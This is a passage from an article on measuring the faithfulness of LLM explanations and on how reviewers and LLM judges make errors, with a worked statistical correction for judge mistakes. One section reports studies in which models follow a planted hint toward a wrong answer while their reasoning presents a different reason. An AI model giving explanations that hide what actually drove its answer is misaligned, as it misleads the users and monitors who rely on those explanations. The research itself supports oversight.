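The Llama models had very high CC-SHAP scores but missed most of the phishing emails. In one case, Llama 2 called a fake Chase Bank survey legitimate and scored 0.99, while WizardLM-2 recognised the fraud and scored 0.29. A model can explain a bad decision faithfully, so these scores don't show a fault in CC-SHAP, but the measure can't replace a check of the verdict.

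The size of the scores is harder to accept. In Parcalabescu and Frank's main results, average scores for 11 models on three tasks ranged from −0.21 to 0.35, and the same Llama 2 model scored slightly below zero on explanations given after the answer. The tasks were different, but the jump to 0.97 in Kuikel and colleagues' study suggests that their adaptation of the method also affected the scores. With 20 emails of each type, their study supports a warning about high scores but not a ranking of the models.

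### Self-consistency and inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure *self-consistency* rather than faithfulness. A test that changes the input can show whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. But a model could produce its answers and its explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

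They also ran seven earlier tests and CC-SHAP on the same models. On one dataset, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from Llama 2 (7B) passed, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, often got 0% or 100% because its output hardly changed when its input did. If the tests all measured faithfulness, their results should agree much better.

The objection is sound, but it matters less when the test is used to reject an explanation than when it is used to confirm one. If changing only the postcode reverses a refusal, the postcode affected the decision, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that denies this is wrong about the model's behaviour. Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the evaluator may not have thought to change the factor that affected the decision.

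Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested explanations by measuring the model's internal states with *activation patching*. They ran the model on a normal input and on an altered one that led to a different answer. They then reran the altered input with one internal state copied from the normal run, and measured how much this restored the original answer. They repeated this for many states to map which ones mattered for the answer, then made a second map for the explanation and compared the two.

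Yeo and colleagues also criticise CC-SHAP because hiding words creates inputs unlike those the model normally receives. In their test, they changed the answer by swapping a few words. Shapley values ranked those words above the others in only 12% of the altered cases, while patching did so in nearly 95%. However, patching works by swapping those same words, so the comparison favours it. Patching does use the model's internals, but two similar maps still don't show that the explanation correctly describes how the model decided. Yeo and colleagues accept that complete proof would require reverse-engineering billions of parameters.

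Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, evaluated faithfulness tests on models whose reasons they had tried to control. They gave one version of a model the false information that Berlin is the capital of France, and another the false information that London is. Both versions should deny that Paris is the capital, but "because Berlin is the capital" is a faithful explanation only for the first. For that version, a good test should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one, which random scoring would do half the time.

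No test did significantly better than guessing on all four tasks with both models. The most reliable one rewords part of the model's step-by-step reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored 51% to 61%, and five of its eight results were significantly above 50%. CC-SHAP ranged from 35% to 90% on explanations given after the answer, with most results near 50%. A pass-or-fail test often gives both explanations the same result, and the scoring counts these ties as failures, so the inserted-word test's score of 0% throughout doesn't mean it always rated the wrong explanation higher. Continuous versions of other tests did much better than their pass-or-fail versions, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's call to measure faithfulness by degree.

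The planted facts may not always have worked. On the analogies task, which produced both the 35% and the 90%, a check suggested that more than half of the edits had failed. Tests with other designs also fail. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a measure of how much the answer shifts when an evaluator removes the model's reasoning. The measure ranked two models in the wrong order according to an external criterion.

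### Deciding whether the explanation admits the influence

Even when an experiment has shown what changed the answer, someone has to decide whether the explanation admits it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic ways of deciding this. Twelve open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's suggestion. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and had each method judge whether the model's step-by-step reasoning acknowledged the hint:

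- **Text patterns:** a program searched for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful.
- **Patterns and a panel:** three LLMs voted on the cases that the patterns had missed, which gave 82.6%.
- **Claude Sonnet 4:** a single LLM judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, which gave 69.7%.

The figure for text patterns is uncertain, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The other two figures are consistent with the breakdown, and the gap between them depends strongly on the hint:

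| Hint | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's suggestion | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| "Unethical" hint | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
| "Grader" hint | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |

In a typical disagreement, the model mentions that a professor suggested B, then adds that its analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The patterns count this as faithful because the text mentions the hint, while Claude counts it as unfaithful because the text presents the analysis as the reason for choosing B. For suggestions, 883 cases passed only the patterns and panel, and 2 passed only Claude. With such different pass rates, kappa could hardly have been higher than 0.06, so the low value reflects Claude's stricter standard and not random error.

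Young considers both standards defensible. Claude's standard seems better for someone who wants to know why the model gave its answer, since the hint had changed the answer in these cases and the text gives a different reason. The looser standard suits a monitor that only needs to find traces of a hint.

The choice of method also affects comparisons between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the patterns and panel (98.9%) but seventh under Claude (68.3%). DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% under the patterns and panel and 74.8% under Claude. An earlier study that used a different prompt, model version and judge had reported 39%. A difference between two published rates may therefore reflect the methods more than the models.

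Young had no human labels to compare with the three methods. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings is weaker here, because the experiment has already shown that the hint influenced the model, and a person only has to check whether the text gives the hint as a reason. Reviewers would still need a written rule for cases where the text mentions the hint but gives independent analysis as the reason.

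## Errors human reviewers make

Evaluators score automatic checks against people's grades, so mistakes in the grades distort the scores. Suppose 300 of 1,000 explanations are flawed, and reviewers find 240 of these but also wrongly fault 35 of the 700 sound ones. Measured against the reviewers' grades, a check that flagged exactly the 300 flawed explanations would have a recall of 87% (240/275) and a false alarm rate of 8% (60/725), while a check that copied all the reviewers' mistakes would get a perfect score.

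### How much reviewers disagree

Evaluators rarely know how many mistakes their reviewers make, but they can measure how often two reviewers disagree. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) had five LLMs search computer activity logs for signs of an attack and explain what they found. When a model found a real attack, an LLM judge rated its explanation from 1 to 5 by comparing it with a description of the attack. To validate the judge, two of the researchers rated 30 of the explanations on the same scale.

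The two researchers agreed with each other at a weighted kappa of 0.409, and the judge agreed with their consensus at 0.575. Weighted kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. A consensus is easier to match than a single rater because it usually contains less random error, so the judge's higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that it is more reliable than a person.

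In an invented example, two raters and a judge each give the right pass-or-fail grade 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of the explanations (64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong). The raters discuss the other 32% and choose the right grade for three quarters of them, so their consensus is right 88% of the time. The judge agrees with this consensus on 73% of the explanations, more often than the raters agree with each other, although it is no more accurate than either rater.

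The same effect can be roughly estimated for the real figures by treating kappa as a correlation and the consensus as the average of two ratings. The judge's agreement with a single researcher would then be about

$$0.575 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.409}{2}} \approx 0.48$$

With only 30 explanations, the difference between 0.48 and 0.41 could easily be due to chance. Anand and colleagues report that the ratings were within one point of each other 93.3% of the time in both comparisons. That is a weak test, because the judge's average rating on each task was between 3.8 and 4.6. A rater who gave every explanation a 4 would be within one point of every 3, 4 and 5.

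*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) evaluated explanations made of text extracted from legal cases. A small language model predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation, and two methods extracted the text that had influenced the prediction. A legal expert also marked the relevant passages in the same ten cases. A second expert read all 30 sets of passages without the rest of the case, and judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. One method's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other's failed both in seven.

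These results provide little evidence about explanations that an LLM writes in prose. The methods only copied text, and the expert's main complaint was that the fragments, such as "stated that, based", made no sense. The results also come from one expert's reading of ten cases. The expert could probably tell which passages a program had chosen, because those passages were in lower case and contained stray symbols. Three LLM judges graded the same passages, and the highest kappa between a judge and the expert was 0.40. The 95% confidence interval, 0.05 to 0.71, includes both near-chance and good agreement.

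The title refers to experts disagreeing with the methods, not with each other. An earlier stage of the project measured agreement between experts on whether single passages supported the outcome. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.73 for one method's passages and 0.53 for the other's. The experts had already refined their guidelines on 12 pilot decisions, and they spent about an hour on each decision.

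### Experts and lay readers

Expertise affects which mistakes a reviewer notices. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, recruited nine AI experts and 11 laypeople to rate answers to questions about loan and diabetes-risk predictions. Some answers came from fixed templates, and others from an OpenAI model that had the same information. The average ratings, from 1 to 5, were:

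| | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness, experts | 4.54 | 3.82 |
| Factual correctness, laypeople | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Usefulness, experts | 2.94 | 4.19 |
| Usefulness, laypeople | 2.49 | 3.94 |

Feustel and colleagues report that laypeople considered the LLM's answers more accurate, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.42). It is safer to conclude that the experts found the LLM's answers less accurate and the laypeople did not. Both groups found them much more useful.

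The experts' ratings of the template and the LLM differed most for answers about a chart of how much each factor contributed to a prediction (4.55 for the template and 2.35 for the LLM). The researchers had reversed the direction of the bars to make the chart easier to read, and the LLM sometimes interpreted them the usual way. Laypeople also rated the LLM's answers as less accurate here (3.29 against 3.91), but they still preferred them.

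Within each group, people hardly agreed on factual correctness. Alpha was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for laypeople, even though it was calculated from only the three most consistent raters in each group. The experts were stricter with the LLM on average, but a single expert's rating was a poor indicator of whether a particular answer was accurate. Technical problems kept some participants from seeing the charts, and only seven people rated all 20 pairs of answers. The experts knew about AI but may not have known about lending or medicine.

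### Missed details

Many errors come from reading too quickly or relying on memory, as Thakur and colleagues suspected when they re-examined citation grades. Annotators in *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) made similar errors when they recorded how each research paper's data had been produced, for example whether people or a model had written the labels. A re-check of 100 records found that 26% were still wrong after quality assurance, often because the annotators had overlooked a detail. The 26% is uncertain because the re-checkers used the output of GPT-4.1 mini, which may have influenced them.

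Giving reviewers less to read can help, but they can still grade a claim wrongly, even if they read everything they are given correctly, because the evidence they need may be in material they were not shown. For *VeriTrail* (2025), which presents a method for tracing claims to their sources, annotators saw only nine or ten articles per claim to avoid overloading them. Some claims turned out to need evidence from other articles.

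There is less direct evidence about reviewers' reliance on memory. Feustel and colleagues tried to prevent it by telling raters to use only the supplied information and to count anything beyond it as incorrect, however plausible. This rule works for checking whether a source supports a claim, but not for checking whether the claim is true.

### Anchoring on a machine's label

People who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. The TREC study could not isolate this effect. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a cleaner design, in which different people labelled the same 200 quotations with and without suggestions. The quotations came from conversations about COVID-19 in New York, and the labels were themes such as distrust of vaccines. Five crowd workers labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose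 it.

Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had assigned. When they could see GPT-4's labels, they chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Telling them the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect, and the suggestions did not save time.

GPT-4's labels were the same in both conditions, but its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers compared them with labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Workers applied the theme of basing decisions on data to 4 quotations without suggestions and to 19 with them. Some of the extra labels may have been good labels the workers would otherwise have missed. Even so, an evaluator can't measure how well a model agrees with people by using grades the model has influenced.

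Shared suggestions also make reviewers agree more with each other, whether or not the suggestions are right. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five workers when they saw no suggestions, compared with 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence of accuracy if they all saw the same machine grade. These were crowd workers interpreting conversations, so the effect may be smaller for experts or for questions with a clear answer.

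*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a task with clear answers, in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emission figures against tables in company reports. Some of them had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error. They corrected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than the others, although overall accuracy differed by only about two percentage points. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect.

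People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so this does not show that making reviewers more sceptical would help. The finding about extra work is easier to apply. If a review form accepts an approval with one click but demands a written reason for a rejection, reviewers will probably let more flaws through. Asking for a short reason in both cases removes the incentive to approve.

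### Persuasion by fluent explanations

An explanation can also influence the person who is supposed to check it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and judged whether each was correct. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

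| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both correct and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that such arguments and the model's reasoning persuade people without informing them, but in their data every kind of explanation widened the gap between the acceptance of correct and wrong answers. The full reasoning text widened it as much as the arguments for and against did. People who saw the reasoning text accepted many more correct answers than people who saw no explanation, and about as many wrong ones.

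The researchers also state that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more correct answers and to reject more wrong ones. In their table, the summaries also did both, but by a smaller margin. Each condition included only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so even the drop from 54.2% to 46.9% could be due to chance. Presenting both sides is promising but needs a larger test.

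The participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning text in only 56.5% of cases. When they found this reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. They judged 56% of the answers correctly in these cases, compared with 67% when they did not find the text helpful.

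Even when participants said they knew the answer immediately, they misjudged between 20% and 38% of the AI's answers, depending on the condition. These groups were small, and a qualified expert with the source at hand should do better.

Ratings of how useful an explanation seems can't replace a test of whether people catch its errors. For example, *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) divides an explanation into self-contained steps, each linked to the earlier steps it depends on. Users rated this format more useful and easier to use. It plausibly helps them find mistakes too, but the higher ratings alone don't establish that.

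### Errors and legitimate disagreements

Some disagreements between reviewers are about policy and would remain even if everyone read the log carefully. Anand and colleagues examined 19 false alarms that at least four of their five models had raised. Four concerned activity that a security team might reasonably want to investigate, such as disabling a system's integrity checks, but that the dataset's creators had labelled harmless. One reviewer might fault an explanation for calling such activity suspicious, while another might accept it because their own organisation would treat the activity as a threat.

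Other disagreements concern where one label ends and the next begins. In *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for verifying claims made in peer reviews, the automatic labels matched a human consensus on 271 of 300 claims. The threshold for partial support differed slightly between the automatic and human labels, and two human annotators also had to discuss such cases before agreeing. A more precise definition of "partial" might help here, but it would not help a reader who had overlooked a sentence.

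A procedure called VariErr tries to separate mistakes from reasonable differences. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, describe how it works for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another:

1. Several experts label each pair of sentences independently and give a reason for every label.
2. They then see everyone's labels and reasons, and judge whether each reason is valid.
3. A label counts as an error if none of its reasons is judged valid.

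Suppose one expert says that "They are having a chat" follows from "People are talking", and another says that it may not, because the people could be giving speeches. If both reasons are judged valid in the second round, both labels are kept. If an expert chose "contradiction" after misreading "talking" as "walking", that reason should be rejected and its label would count as an error.

The same procedure could work for expert review of explanations. A reviewer who fails an explanation would state the reason, and the other reviewers would check it against the source. If valid reasons remain on both sides, the evaluator can record the explanation as disputed instead of giving it a single grade. This requires a second round of expert time, and the experts may still make the same mistake.

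Zuo and colleagues used LLMs for both rounds to save human effort. The models produced reasons for nearly every possible label, including implausible ones. When they rated their own reasons one at a time, the average validity score was between 0.71 and 0.85 out of 1, depending on the model. When they also saw their competing reasons, the average fell to between 0.50 and 0.73. People may also become more critical when they see alternatives, but this experiment tested only models.

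### Improving the review

Hiding the automatic grade until each reviewer has recorded their own is the best-supported improvement, given the size of the anchoring effect. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a review that did this, in which two annotators classified the error in each of 178 peer-review comments that an expert had judged incorrect. They saw the comment, the expert's reason and the full paper under review, but not GPT-5.5's label. They read the comments in different random orders so that tiredness towards the end would not affect the same comments for both. GPT-5.5 had worked without the paper, so the annotators could catch mistakes it could not have detected.

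To keep reviewers from missing details, an evaluator can have them grade one claim at a time. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) did this for numbers in papers written by AI agents. Annotators decided whether each number was traceable to the experiment's files, came from the wrong source, was not in the files at all, or was not a result. The screen highlighted the number and showed the three best-matching entries from the files. This makes careless reading less likely and gives reviewers little reason to rely on memory. The annotators could also open other files, which matters because a program that selects the evidence can miss the right entry.

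A claim-by-claim rubric also needs a grade for the explanation as a whole, because an explanation like the `sprintf` one can contain several true statements and still name the wrong line as the cause. The rubric needs a separate question about omissions too.

Reviewers need a way to settle their disagreements. *Beyond fabrication* leaves them unresolved and reports its results twice, once against the first annotator's labels and once for only the claims on which both annotators agreed. The second version probably makes an automatic check look better than it is, because it leaves out many of the hardest cases. *VeriTrail* uses the author's label when the annotators had no majority or had made a clear mistake. Every claim then has a label, but the person who developed the method decides the contested ones. It would be better to have them decided by an expert who had no part in building the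 check and, ideally, doesn't know who gave which label.

The evaluator should keep the reviewers' original grades after the discussion and use them to calculate agreement. Comparing the original and final grades also shows whether one reviewer changed their mind far more often than the others, possibly out of deference rather than because of better evidence.

Agreement between reviewers doesn't measure how many flaws they miss, since two people can overlook the same one. An evaluator can estimate this by adding explanations with seeded errors to the review without telling the reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, their estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 92%. The estimate applies to real flaws only if the seeded ones are about as hard to spot. A reversed verdict would be too easy; an explanation that blames a harmless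 but suspicious-looking line would be better.

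## Correcting an automatic check with a reviewed sample

An evaluator who has 1,000 explanations but only enough expert time to grade 150 can combine the experts' grades with an automatic check. The check covers every explanation, and the experts' grades show how often the check is wrong. Together they give an estimate of how many explanations are flawed, with a margin of error. The methods below treat the experts' grades as correct, so any mistakes in them carry over into the estimate.

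### Reviewing passes as well as flags

In the earlier invented example, a verdict match flagged 50 of 1,000 explanations and passed 950. Suppose the experts now review all 50 flags and find 40 flawed explanations, then review 100 randomly chosen passes and find 27. In total, 67 of the 150 reviewed explanations (45%) are flawed. That isn't a fair estimate for the whole set, because the experts read every flag but only about one pass in ten. The evaluator has to weight each group by its share of the whole:

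$$0.95 \times 0.27 + 0.05 \times 0.80 = 0.2965$$

About 30% of the explanations are therefore flawed. Statisticians call this a *stratified* estimate because it divides the set into groups (strata) and samples each separately.

The flags add no sampling error, since the experts read all of them. For the passes, the standard error of the 27% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{100}} \approx 0.044$$

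Multiplying by the weight of 0.95 gives 0.042, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 times 0.042, or about 8 percentage points, on either side of the estimate. The true rate is probably between 21% and 38%.

If the experts had read only the flagged explanations, they would have learned that 80% of the flags are right, but not how many flawed explanations the check had passed. The check's recall would be 100% if none of the 950 passed explanations were flawed, but 13% if 260 were. The sample of passes suggests that the check missed about 257 flawed explanations, so its recall is about 13%, with a plausible range of 11% to 19%.

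Reading every flagged explanation is useful if someone has to act on the flags, but it isn't the best way to estimate the overall rate. The experts spent a third of their time on flagged explanations, which make up only 5% of the set, so a simple random sample of 150 explanations would have given a margin of error of about 7 points instead of 8.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

An evaluator may know a check's recall and false alarm rate from an earlier review but have only the flag rate for a new batch. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this situation in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

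Let $\theta$ be the unknown share of flawed explanations, $r$ the recall and $a$ the false alarm rate. The flag rate $p$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$p = r\,\theta + a\,(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{r - a}$$

In the example, the weighted sample implies a recall of 13.49% (40 of about 296.5 flawed explanations) and a false alarm rate of 1.42% (10 of about 703.5 sound ones). The correction then gives

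$$\theta = \frac{0.05 - 0.0142}{0.1349 - 0.0142} \approx 0.297$$

This must equal the stratified estimate because both use the same data. The weighting is essential here too. Without it, the 150 reviews would give a recall of 60% (40 of 67) and a false alarm rate of 12% (10 of 83), which would make the corrected share of flawed explanations −15%.

The correction divides by the gap between recall and the false alarm rate, so a small gap magnifies every error. In the example the gap is 0.12, which multiplies errors in the flag rate by about eight. Even if the evaluator knew both error rates exactly, the flag rate in a batch of 1,000 would vary by about 1.4 points by chance, so the estimate would vary by about 11 points.

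A still weaker check shows how bad this can get. With a recall of 6% and a false alarm rate of 4%, the gap is 0.02:

| Flags in 1,000 explanations | Estimated share flawed |
|---|---|
| 36 | −20% |
| 46 | 30% |
| 56 | 80% |

A difference of ten flags could easily be due to chance. If the check flags flawed and sound explanations at the same rate, its overall flag rate contains no information about $\theta$ and the formula divides by zero.

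Recall minus the false alarm rate is called *Youden's J*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J and its confidence interval with every corrected result.

The correction can also be less accurate than ignoring the judge and averaging the human grades. Lee and colleagues worked out when this happens, assuming the judge can grade an unlimited number of cases. Their formula implies that a judge equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers must be right more than about 85% of the time for the correction to help. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

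### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach, which doesn't divide by anything. Their method combines a small set of trusted labels with many machine predictions and makes no assumptions about the system that produced the predictions. To estimate the share of flawed explanations, an evaluator would proceed as follows:

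1. Run the check on every explanation.
2. Have experts grade a random sample, whatever the check's results were.
3. For each reviewed explanation, subtract the check's result (1 for a flag, 0 for a pass) from the expert's grade (1 for flawed, 0 for sound). A missed flaw gives 1, a false alarm gives −1, and agreement gives 0.
4. Add the average difference to the flag rate among the unreviewed explanations.

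With $\hat{y}$ for the check's result, $y$ for the expert's grade, $n$ unreviewed explanations and $m$ reviewed ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{unreviewed}} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{reviewed}} (y_j - \hat{y}_j)$$

Suppose the experts review a representative sample of 100 explanations. They find 26 flaws that the verdict match missed and one false alarm, so the average difference is 0.25, or 25 percentage points. Adding this to the flag rate of 5% gives a corrected estimate of 30%.

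The method helps only if the check and the experts usually agree, because the differences then vary less than the grades themselves. *PPI++* (2023) points out that with inaccurate predictions, the interval can even be wider than one from the trusted labels alone. It introduces a tuning parameter $\lambda$ to prevent this:

$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y}_{\text{reviewed}} + \lambda\left(\bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{unreviewed}} - \bar{\hat{y}}_{\text{reviewed}}\right)$$

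With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the experts' grades, and with $\lambda = 1$ it is the original method. A program chooses the value that gives the narrowest interval. The next table compares the margins of error for 100 random reviews out of 1,000 explanations, using the invented verdict match and a much better invented check:

| Method | Verdict match (recall 13%, false alarms 1.4%) | Better check (recall 90%, false alarms 5%) |
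|---|---|---|
| Expert grades alone | ±9.0 points | ±9.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±9.0 points | ±5.8 points |
| The same with the best $\lambda$ | ±8.7 points | ±5.4 points |

With the better check, 100 reviews are as informative as well over 200 without it. The verdict match adds almost no information, so an evaluator who has only that check might as well average the experts' grades.

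Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that for pass-or-fail results, the tuned version is equivalent in large samples to the simpler stratified estimate, which needs no special software. The evaluator takes the share of flawed explanations among the reviewed passes and among the reviewed flags, and weights each share by the size of its group.

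They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of each dataset (roughly 40 to 50 votes) as the trusted sample. With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the 90% intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96, which covers most of the possible range. The tuned method narrowed this to 0.27 to 0.30, but the usual formula gives a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 from the 40 to 50 votes alone. The judges in this test agreed with the voters too rarely for their verdicts to add much.

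The one remaining advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Lee and colleagues emphasise, is that it still works when the share of flawed explanations changes, as long as the check's recall and false alarm rate stay the same. Suppose the share rises to 50% in the next batch. The flag rate rises to 7.5%, and the correction correctly gives 50%. An evaluator who instead reused the old shares of flawed explanations, 27% among passes and 80% among flags, would estimate only 31%. If the evaluator reviews a fresh random sample from the new batch, this problem disappears and the tuned method is the better choice.

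### Correcting the 30.3% figure

The judge's error rates in the study by Lu and colleagues, 9% for MISMATCH labels and 1.5% for MATCH labels, allow a correction of the 30.3% of correct verdicts with a mismatched root cause. Keeping 91% of the mismatches and adding the missed flaws among the matches gives

$$0.303 \times 0.91 + 0.697 \times 0.015 \approx 0.286$$

The corrected rate is 28.6%, with a margin of about 1.7 points because the review covered only 200 explanations with each label.

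This calculation assumes that the judge's labels are wrong equally often whether the verdict is correct or not. The reviewers drew their sample from all outputs, and only about a quarter of the mismatches had a correct verdict, so their 200 mismatches would include only about 51 with a correct verdict. The corrected rate would be about 21% if all 18 wrong MISMATCH labels were among those 51, and about 31% if none were.

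The Rogan–Gladen correction gives another answer from the same review. Across all outputs, the judge's recall was about 99% and its false alarm rate about 13%. If these rates also hold among correct verdicts, the corrected rate is

$$\frac{0.303 - 0.132}{0.990 - 0.132} \approx 0.20$$

The two results differ because the first assumes that the same share of MISMATCH labels is wrong in both groups, while the second assumes that the judge wrongly rejects the same share of sound explanations in both. The second assumption may be more realistic. Few explanations for wrong verdicts are sound, so most of the judge's false alarms would have to be among the correct verdicts. The true rate could then be well below 28.6%. Lu and colleagues could settle this without new reviews by counting the judge's errors separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.

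### Deciding whether a judge may replace a person

A corrected estimate describes a whole set of explanations, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether the judge's grade for a single explanation is as trustworthy as a person's. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for this. It requires at least three people to grade the same set of explanations, usually 50 to 100.

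The test sets aside one expert at a time and compares that expert with the judge. For each explanation, it counts how many of the remaining experts agree with the judge and how many agree with the expert who was set aside. Suppose that, out of 100 explanations, the judge matches more of the remaining experts than expert A does on 10, A matches more on 14, and the two tie on 76. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as A on 86% of the explanations, and A does at least as well as the judge on 90%.

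Because a judge is much cheaper than an expert, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. The evaluator chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, for which Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 with experts, 0.15 with trained annotators and 0.1 with crowd workers. A paired t-test then checks whether the judge's disadvantage is significantly smaller than the margin. In the example, the disadvantage is 0.04 and its standard error is 0.049:

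$$t = \frac{0.04 - 0.2}{0.049} \approx -3.3$$

The p-value is below 0.001, so the judge "wins" against expert A, although A did slightly better. With a margin of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.11 and the judge would lose. The evaluator repeats the comparison for every expert and corrects for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts, which here means at least two of the three.

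The result depends heavily on the margin. In the study's experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05. The suggested margin is also largest for experts, whose judgment is most needed where mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if the evaluator can justify them, and the harm a missed flaw could do is a good reason for a smaller margin.

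Rare flaws cause a more serious problem. Suppose 10 of 100 explanations are flawed, all three experts recognise every flawed one, and the judge marks all 100 as sound. The judge ties with each expert on the 90 sound explanations and loses on the other 10, so its disadvantage is 0.1. With the suggested margin of 0.2, $t$ is again about −3.3, and the judge passes the test with a recall of zero. A similar problem arose in a dataset of summaries where people had given 89% of the items the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B, a small model, did best on this criterion because it gave top scores about as often. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight, and anyone who tests a judge of explanations should probably do so.

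*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't require the same people to grade every item. It repeatedly draws three human grades per item, replaces one with the judge's grade, and measures how this changes the chance-corrected agreement among the three. The judge passes if disagreement very likely rises by no more than 10%. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall no lower than 0.56. The judge that passes everything would fail this test because the experts agree perfectly, which makes the margin zero.

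The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with the default prompt. Using each model's best prompt raised this to 95 (47%), but some of the increase may be luck, because the best prompt was chosen from several attempts on the same items. On one dataset with independent correct answers, 8 of the 9 setups that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough.

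Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because random answers can pass when people agree so little. Passing also justifies replacing only one member of a panel, since three copies of the same judge would agree perfectly even if they were all wrong.

If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether their grades or the judge's are closer to the expert's. The test shows whether the judge is better than these substitutes, but not whether it is as good as a second expert.

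### How many explanations to review

A clean result from a small sample proves little. Suppose experts review 28 randomly chosen passes and find no flaws. If the true rate of flaws were $e$, the chance of this result would be $(1 - e)^{28}$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/28} \approx 0.10$$

So about one pass in ten could be flawed, and the experts would still have a 5% chance of finding no flaws. To rule out a 5% flaw rate with the same confidence, they would have to review 59 passes without finding a flaw, and to rule out 1% they would need 299.

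Estimating a check's recall takes many reviews because only the flawed explanations in the sample count. If 5% of explanations are flawed, a random sample of 100 contains about five flawed ones, and a check that catches four of the five could have a true recall anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many reviews. Deliberately planting errors can supply more flawed cases.

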